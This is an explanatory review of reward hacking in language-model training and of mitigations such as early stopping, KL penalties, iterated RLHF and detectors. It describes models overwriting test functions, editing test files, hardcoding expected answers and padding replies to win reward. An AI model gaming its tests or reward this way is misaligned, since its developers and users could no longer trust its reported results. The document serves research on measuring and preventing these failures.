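# How well have mitigations for reward hacking in language-model training worked? The record from 2020 to 2025

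## What is reward hacking in language-model training, and how can a remedy be judged?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score in training without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. The problem is older than language models. One program, trained on a boat-racing game, spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Language models are prone to the same failure because developers train them on scores that only stand in for their real aims. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed unit tests (short programs that check other programs) for working code (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*).

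Developers have tried many remedies since 2020. Some stop training early or limit how much it can change the model. Others combine several reward signals, close loopholes in the training tasks, or penalize the hacks that a monitor catches. One recent method gives the model permission to hack during training.

### How the training works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Together these probabilities determine how likely the model is to write any given response. Researchers call a model in training the policy. In each round, the policy receives a prompt and writes one or more responses, a scoring system gives each response a number called the proxy reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm uses only the proxy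 reward, not the designers' actual aim, so it reinforces high-scoring responses whatever the reason for their scores.

The number can come from a model of human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a second model learns to predict their choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to turn its text-completing model GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Finally, OpenAI trained the policy on 31,000 further prompts, with that score as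 its reward.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over the comparisons. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities.

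A reward model is only a rough guide to people's preferences, even before anyone optimizes against it. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training group about 70% of the time. Training then pushes the policy towards responses unlike those that people compared, and the scores for these responses are even less reliable. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of a long-winded reply that failed to answer the user but received a good score from several reward models. A policy that learns to pad its answers this way is hacking its reward model.

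In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check called a verifier replaces the reward model. It might compare a final answer with a known solution or run unit tests on a program. Verifiers don't reward padding, but they check only a narrow part of what the designers want, and sometimes the policy can access the verifier itself. Even so, people often assume that verifiers are robust, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

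*Steering RL Training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a simple example of reward hacking. The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on programming problems. A function called run_tests(), named in the prompt, checked each solution. The researchers deliberately left a loophole that let a solution overwrite this function with its own version, but the prompt did not mention it. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. It found the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it hacked about 79% of the time. With the loophole closed, the same training produced almost no hacking.

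### KL divergence

Several remedies work by limiting how far the policy moves from the model it started as, which requires a measure of distance. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy P and a starting model Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose only two responses are possible, one short and one padded. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy pads 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the starting model had padded only 10% of the time, the same trained policy would have a divergence of 1.76 nats. The divergence rises steeply when the policy often produces responses that were unlikely under the starting model. It is not a true distance, because swapping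 the two distributions in the first case gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37.

Real models have too many possible responses to sum over. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers instead sample responses from the policy, divide each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios.

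KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, not whether the change is good. A policy that moved from 50% to 90% *short* answers would also have a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) add in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a policy can change a lot without any effect on its reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

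### Overoptimization and reward hacking

Researchers often use these two terms interchangeably, but they are worth keeping apart. Overoptimization is a measurable stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. The gold reward is a stronger or independent score used only for measurement. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained policies against weaker reward models trained to reproduce its judgments. The large model's score first rose and then fell.

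Reward hacking is the wider class, covering any behaviour that gains proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend and would not endorse. Wang and colleagues sort such behaviour by what it exploits. Their range starts with surface features of the text, such as length or agreement with the user, continues through invented reasoning and manipulation of the judge, and ends with the policy rewriting its own tests.

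*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Its example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the reverse. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. But the paper proves that once the policy may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Practically every reward can therefore be hacked in principle. The theorem does not show that training will find the hack, so a remedy can still succeed by making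 that unlikely.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition also needs a threshold, so that hacking has occurred only if the true reward ends up below a stated level. This fits overoptimization well, but it misses some behaviour that most developers would want to know about. In the run_tests() experiment, about another 14% of the trained model's responses solved the problem correctly and also overwrote the tests, so their gold reward was perfect. A model that habitually overwrites its tests will also pass when its answer is wrong, and counting only wrong answers would understate how often it overwrites them.

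### What a remedy has to show

At a minimum, a remedy must improve a measure that played no part in training. The proxy reward cannot serve as that measure, since a successful hack raises it too. In RLVR experiments, researchers can sometimes compute true performance exactly. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a small coding task that involved combining given numbers to reach a target. The training reward depended on a test file that the model could edit, while the researchers privately checked the arithmetic. They counted an attempt as a hack if it passed the test but failed the arithmetic check.

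Answers in RLHF cannot be checked like arithmetic, so researchers tend to use a stronger model as the judge, which is weaker evidence than it looks. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. They suspected that it might share the smaller models' errors, so they added a separate language model as a second judge. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this worry is justified. If every judge overrates padded answers by one point, the scores will be the same as if padded answers really were one point better, so comparing the judges cannot separate the two cases. Adding one stronger judge does not settle the matter, because when it disagrees with the others, there is no way to tell from the scores whether it is wrong or they all are. Afrin and Shihab recommend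 two outside measures that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a judge from outside the training process.

A remedy should also be judged by whether it reduces hacking or merely shifts it. Hacking is *reduced* if it falls across all the methods open to the policy, including on tasks outside the training set. It has *shifted* if one kind of hack replaces another, or if the hacking moves to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues' results show how easily one could confuse the two. One model, with seven billion parameters, hacked in 96% of its attempts, always by changing the test file. A smaller model with a different training history hacked in 61%. It never touched the test file, and instead changed the target number in the problem to one it could reach. Locking the test file would have blocked every hack by the larger model and none by the smaller one. An evaluation would need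 to check whether the larger model would then have discovered the smaller one's method.

A remedy should also be judged by how well the model still learns the intended task. A policy that learns nothing from its reward will not learn to hack it, so a hack rate of zero is easy to get and means little on its own. *Steering RL Training* sensibly compares each remedy with a model trained on the same problems with the loophole closed. To match that model, a remedy must show no significant rise in hacking and no significant loss of coding accuracy. This comparison is fairer than one with an untreated, hacking model, because hacking can itself harm performance. Khalifa and colleagues saw some models abandon correct solutions as they learned to cheat.

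Finally, a remedy should keep working with longer training and stronger models. The run_tests() loophole took at least 80 steps to appear, so almost any remedy would have seemed to work at step 50. The choice of model can be just as misleading. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on their task, only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which contained hacks, and trained them again. Hacking peaked at 80 to 90% in two of them but stayed near zero in Llama 3.1 8B, so even a useless remedy would have seemed completely successful if tested only on that model.

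### Why a hack rate depends on its detector

Outside such purpose-built tasks, a person or an automated check has to decide which responses count as hacks, and that decision can change the measured rate by a factor of ten. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 145 clearly specified problems in an environment that made cheating easy. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the expected test answers directly into its program in 2.1% of cases. In another 20.7%, it submitted a partial method that suited many of the tests but did not solve the general problem. *EvilGenie* classed these partial methods as undesirable but not as reward hacking. Counting them as hacks would raise the rate from about 2% to about 23%.

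Automatic detectors make different kinds of mistakes. Gabor and colleagues kept some tests hidden from the agents, expecting hacks to pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Some honest programs failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case, and some of Claude's partial methods passed every hidden test. A detector for edits to the test files flagged Google's Gemini six times for deleting a file, though its solutions were correct and the deletions looked like tidying up. Language models used as judges did best. On the clearly specified problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack, but the whole data set contained only 12 confirmed cases, and people did not review most of the submissions that the judge had passed.

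Larger comparisons are less reassuring. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors on about 5,000 responses from six public data sets. With the same cut-off, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean responses and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. On similar material, a policy that never hacked would therefore appear to have a hack rate of 2% or 35%, depending on the detector. The four strongest detectors that covered all the data had detection rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on two collections of long, tool-using tasks than on the rest. Those collections differ from the rest in many ways, so length and tool use may not be the cause. Still, a developer who moved from short answers to long tasks could see the measured hack rate fall even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

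Detectors make mistakes partly because they aren't shown enough. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task, the agent's transcript and the final result for 40 runs, but no record of what had happened inside the grading system. The model missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than guessing. A transcript shows what an agent tried, but one may need the grader's code to know whether the attempt could have affected the score. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that detectors also often judged a hack harmless because the user in the transcript hadn't noticed it and had accepted the work.

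Using the same detector before and after a remedy removes some of this error if the remedy does not change how often the detector is wrong. This assumption is risky when the detector's output is part of the training reward, because the policy can then get a higher reward by producing responses that the detector misjudges.

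## How long can training continue before quality falls, and does stopping early solve the problem?

The simplest remedy for reward hacking is to stop training before the hacking does much harm. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured how quality changes with further optimization in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, an OpenAI project that trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They optimized a series of policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people's ratings fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually people least liked the summaries that the reward model scored highest.

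Human ratings cost too much to trace this curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with six billion parameters instead. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with it and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one. After setting aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing, they used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then optimize against a proxy for as long as they liked and check the gold score at every stage.

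### The rise and fall of gold reward

They optimized with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters, and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves them unchanged. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This also moves the distribution of responses away from the starting model's, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats when n is 1,000.

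Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described the gold reward for each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's average gold reward to zero. Then

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model and its data. Roughly, α is the rate of improvement and β is the rate at which overoptimization reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

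The formula also shows where training should stop. The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so

log d* = α/β − 1, and d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At its peak, the gold reward is βd*. For example, with the invented values α = 0.7 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d* = exp(1.8), or about 6.05, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 37 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward (invented example) |
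|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4.28 | 1.44 |
| 37 | 6.05 | 1.51 |
| 73 | 8.56 | 1.40 |
| 270 | 16.4 | 0 |
| 366 | 19.1 | −0.72 |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak. Stopping at half the ideal divergence loses about 5% of the possible gain, and stopping at twice the ideal loses about 8%, so a developer who is unsure is better off stopping too early than too late. At about 7.4 times the ideal divergence, the entire gain is lost, whatever the values of α and β, and at ten times the policy is worse than it was before training.

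Training can reach these multiples sooner than their size suggests. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If that holds exactly, a run that peaks at step 1,000 will have lost all its gains by about step 2,700. Adding a KL penalty slowed the growth in divergence but did not improve quality at a given divergence.

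### Why more optimization makes responses worse

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for high proxy scores then partly selects for favorable noise, so a response that scores two points above average on the proxy is truly only one point better on average. With errors of this kind, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy reward but would not fall.

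Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy changes. Suppose that longer answers were usually better in the comparisons used to train the reward model. It may learn to reward length in general, and keep doing so long after extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of error to be the main cause of the fall and to account for most of β.

Their results with different reward models fit this explanation. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore gave a later and higher peak. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times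 on the same comparisons did not improve it.

The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so the result may not hold generally. They also warned that their formulas might not hold for policies that, unlike theirs, could deliberately manipulate the reward.

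The KL divergence at which quality peaks also depends on the optimization method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimization, so a developer can't find a stopping limit with one method and apply it to the other.

### What early stopping needs

Nobody knows α and β before a real training run, so a developer has to detect the peak in quality as it happens. Waiting for the proxy reward to level off may be too late because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, quality can start to fall first. Early stopping therefore needs an independent measure of quality during training.

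Stopping early also requires taking that measure repeatedly during training. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping rules in a simulation of a computing service on which many customers train models. Of the simulated RLHF runs, 60% improved and then got worse, while the rest stayed healthy. The paper's proposed rule tested each run at regular intervals, stopped it after two consecutive falls in the test score and went back to the best saved version. It caught 99% of the runs that went bad and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping at a fixed point, either halfway or 65% of the way through, ended about 65% of the healthy runs early. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off missed more than 60% of the bad runs.

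Those results came from tests after every 15% of a run. With tests only every 30%, the rule detected problems so late that it saved less than 1% of the planned computation, compared with 24% when it tested every 5%. The comparison between rules is useful, but the success rates are probably higher than they would be in real training, because the simulated test score followed true quality with only a little noise. Finding such a score is the hardest part in practice.

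Some evidence from real training suggests that a stand-in can work. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. The resulting model did substantially better than one trained with the same standard reward model but without early stopping, and it also beat one trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the responses, so the result depends on GPT-4 not sharing the reward model's mistakes.

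Even a perfect measure of average quality would not give a stopping point that suits every prompt, because quality peaks at different times for different prompts. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten responses, according to a small proxy model, was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. For this prompt, the gold score rose, fell and rose again while the proxy score never went down. The gold model is itself only a stand-in for human judgment, and it scored the pothole above the sponge.

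Different hacks can also appear at different times. In the run_tests() experiment, stopping at step 80 would have prevented nearly all of the hacking, but also any further legitimate improvement. If there had been a second loophole that was easier to find, training might have had to stop at step 20. When a reward combines several scores, each may become unreliable at a different point in training.

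A policy stopped at peak quality already exploits the reward model's errors to some extent, because by then the harm from exploiting them has grown just large enough to cancel the benefit of further real improvement. The errors also remain in the reward model, so another policy trained on it can learn to exploit them too. Wang and colleagues make the more general point that weaker optimization does not repair an unreliable reward.

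### Training without a separate reward model

One might hope to avoid the problem by getting rid of the reward model. Direct alignment algorithms do this by training the policy straight from people's preferences. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It treats the policy itself as a reward model, with the implied reward

r(y) = c · log(P(y) / Q(y))

where P is the policy, Q is the starting model, and the constant c controls how strongly training holds the policy near its start. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula fits the recorded preferences. There is no separate score to hack.

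Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summarization data. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven settings of c, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data set. For all three methods, the policies' win rate rose and then fell as the divergence increased. With weak constraints, the policies often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse.

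Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. A parabola in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact equation.

Policy size made a clear difference, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it and showed little or none with IPO. The two findings may be compatible, because in direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models were more resistant to overoptimization in the earlier experiments too.

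Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to gaps in the preference data. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison in which A beats B, another in which B beats A, and none that includes C. DPO fits these data equally well if the policy chooses A and B half the time each or if it almost always chooses C. Fitting the data requires only that A and B be equally likely, so training can move probability to a response that no one has judged. Real data sets cover a tiny part of the possible responses and leave many such gaps.

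In the same study, Rafailov and colleagues tried to correct for one known hack, the tendency of models trained with DPO to write longer and longer responses. They added a length penalty to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty changed how quality varied with divergence but did not remove overoptimization, and may have made it worse. At low divergence, the model trained with the penalty also did worse than the one trained without it. The policy could evidently exploit other things besides length.

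Direct alignment does not make the stopping point easier to find, either. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied rewards was clearly related to summary quality, so a developer could not use these figures alone to decide when to stop.

### Collecting new preferences as the policy changes

Early stopping leaves the reward model's errors in place, but new data might correct them. In iterated RLHF, developers train a policy for a while, collect preferences between its latest responses, train a new reward model on them and repeat. The new data can include responses that exploited the previous reward model.

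Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the rounds together give

R = k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain is βd log k. In the invented example above, splitting the distance to the old peak into four rounds would add about 2.1 to the original 1.51. This assumes that distances add up from round to round and that the formula holds for short distances. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption with repeated training.

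Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment on a small scale. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their main reward models had 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the preferences. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed at a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. When they restarted the policy from the original model in each round, the gold reward stayed positive at high divergence by the fourth round.

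Part of this improvement came from having more data. Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked best, and by the fourth round this meant four times as many comparisons. But reward models trained only on the newest preferences also did much better than the first reward model, with no more data. The freshness of the preferences evidently matters as well as their quantity, as one would expect if the damage comes from responses unlike those in the training data.

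The gains shrank after three rounds, and every variant still showed some overoptimization after four. Average scores also didn't show the whole problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the mismatch grew again at high divergence in every round.

New data did not reliably fix a policy that had already overoptimized. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a mixture of the old and new parameters helped on average but failed in the worst cases. Restarting from the original model each round was the safest choice, but it discarded useful learning. Early stopping therefore still matters in iterated RLHF if developers want to build on the previous policy.

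### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues never found a neat rule linking the best stopping point to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence in nats, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

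√(min(log M, K))

They derive this from a simplified model in which each response's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution. Allowing K nats of divergence is roughly like picking the best of e^K responses, and the best of n normal draws improves only with the square root of log n. The comparison data impose a second limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and, in this model, carry no information about any others. Once K exceeds about log M, a wider search can't find better responses except by luck, and with an imperfect reward model it risks finding worse ones.

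Under this rule, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. The gain also grows slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range. A 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences, and the proxy models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward it could achieve by choosing among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, and the square root of M explained 80%. The difference between the first two was clear only for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random errors reversed about a third of the preferences.

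These experiments used best-of-n sampling and a related method that reweights a fixed set of responses, but did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same improvement, so a limit of log M nats would probably stop training much too early. The rule explains why optimizing against a small preference data set stops helping so quickly, but a developer using reinforcement learning would still have to measure quality to find its peak.

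## Does a KL penalty prevent reward hacking?

Early stopping limits how far a policy moves from the starting model by ending its training. A KL penalty subtracts more from the reward the further the policy moves, so training favours a change in behaviour only if it adds more reward than the penalty removes. Developers adopted the penalty widely in RLHF, hoping that the reward model would stay accurate if responses remained similar to those people had compared.

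### The penalized objective

Training with a KL penalty maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π0)

where π is the policy, π0 is the starting model, E[r(y)] is the policy's average proxy reward, and β is the price of each nat of divergence. For any given prompt, the best possible policy is

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its reward. The smaller β is, the more the factor favours high-scoring responses.

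Suppose a hack starts with a probability of 0.09%, as in the run_tests() experiment, and earns a reward of 1, while every other response earns 0.

| β | Factor for the hack, exp(1/β) | Hack rate of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 12% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 95% |
| 0.04 | about 72 billion | over 99.9999% |

If the starting model hacks with probability 0.0009, a policy that always hacks has a KL divergence from it of log(1/0.0009), or about 7 nats. At β = 0.2 the penalty is 1.4 points, which is more than the hack adds to the reward, but at β = 0.1 it is only 0.7, which is less. A hack's rarity offers little protection, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the starting probability. For a hack a thousand times rarer, the divergence would be about 14 nats, so halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 would bring the penalty back to 0.7 points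 and make the hack worthwhile.

A strong enough penalty suppresses the hack, but it suppresses rare correct solutions just as much. If the response that starts at 0.09% is the correct answer to a hard problem, the same table shows how often the best policy solves that problem, which is hardly ever when β = 0.5.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the general pattern. When a verifier gives hacks and correct answers the same reward, the best policy keeps the starting model's ratio of hacks to correct answers on each prompt, whatever the value of β. Hacking can still become much more common overall. Suppose the model starts with a 50% chance of solving an easy problem, no chance of solving a hard one, and a 0.09% chance of hacking each. At β = 0.1, the best policy hacks the easy problem about 0.2% of the time and the hard one 95% of the time.

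*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no KL penalty can guarantee less hacking without a loss of correct responses. The verifier could accept the same responses in two possible worlds, even if the correct ones in the first world are the hacks in the second. Training would be identical in both, so any update that reduced hacking in one would reduce correct responses in the other. To avoid this problem, a developer needs more information about correctness than the verifier provides.

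The penalty does provide a weaker guarantee, which limits how much training can change the hack rate. Moya and colleagues show that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and idealized training, the divergence is at most 1/β nats, and the hack rate can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. To limit the change to ten percentage points by this guarantee alone, β would have to be 50, and the best policy could then raise a 10% success rate only to about 10.2%. The bound is loose, since β = 0.5 suppressed the hack in the example. It also limits only the change in hacking, so a starting model that hacks often may continue to do so.

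### Varying the strength of the penalty

Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties of different strengths on a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and a proxy reward model of the same size. At a given KL divergence, the policy earned the same gold reward with or without a penalty, whatever the penalty's strength. Penalized policies settled at a lower divergence, so the penalty had much the same effect on quality as early stopping.

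The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence. This fits the formula, because the best policy for any β has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence. But proxy reward includes points for responses the reward model overrates, and in this experiment the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward. A developer would therefore need an independent measure of quality to choose β, just as they would to decide when to stop training.

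Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be very sensitive to other training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), already discourages updates that move the policy far from a recent version of itself. This indirectly slowed the policy's drift from the starting model and, for reasons they did not know, apparently led to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did.

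### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a small KL divergence is enough to keep a policy safe from errors in its reward. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's true utility and X is the error. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A distribution is light-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^(−x). The normal distribution is one example. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the chance falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are much more common.

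Now take a policy and a very high score t, and raise the chance of scoring above t to 10/t. The average score rises by about 10 points or more, since each of these rare responses earns at least t. If q is the original chance of scoring above t, the cost in KL divergence is approximately

(10/t) · log((10/t)/q)

With the light tail q = e^(−t), the logarithm grows almost in proportion to t, so dividing by t keeps the KL divergence near 10 nats. With the heavy tail q = 1/t³, the logarithm grows far more slowly than t, so the KL divergence falls towards zero as t increases.

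| Score t | New chance of exceeding t | KL cost with heavy tail (nats) | KL cost with light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The same construction works for a gain of 1,000 points or a million, so when tails are heavy, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility is light-tailed, its average can change only slightly when the KL divergence from the starting model is tiny. A policy can earn an enormous proxy reward but be hardly more useful than the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Such a policy behaves like the starting model almost all the time, so a small sample of its responses would probably look normal.

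The paper also shows that if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's utility grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. They also ran an automated search for token strings that Starling overrated. The highest-scoring string received about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary responses. But Llama was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising the average score by less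 than 0.03 points. A stronger search might find something worse, but these results give no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in the two models.

Even where the tails are heavy, the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Training might well find a different policy that earns a high reward through real improvement. Training would also have to sample the extreme responses to reinforce them, which gives developers a chance to notice the outliers. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out heavy tails but can introduce a new error. In a trading program, for instance, all losses beyond the limit would receive the same penalty, however large they were.

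The light-tailed case offers limited reassurance because it assumes that a reward model's errors are independent of response quality. Gao and colleagues' policies got worse with optimization, which light-tailed, independent errors would not cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the responses a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad.

Selecting harder for reward can fail to find excellent responses even when quality and error are both light-tailed and the errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the reward model scores excellent and terrible responses perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go mostly to mediocre responses that were overrated by chance. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

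### Where the penalty helps

The strongest evidence for the penalty comes from training against reward models and language-model judges. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on small Qwen 2.5 models in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which proposes gradient regularization as an alternative to the penalty. In the table below, the reward-model results are win rates against reference answers, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. The other results are accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

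| Source of reward | Policy size (parameters) | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
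| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

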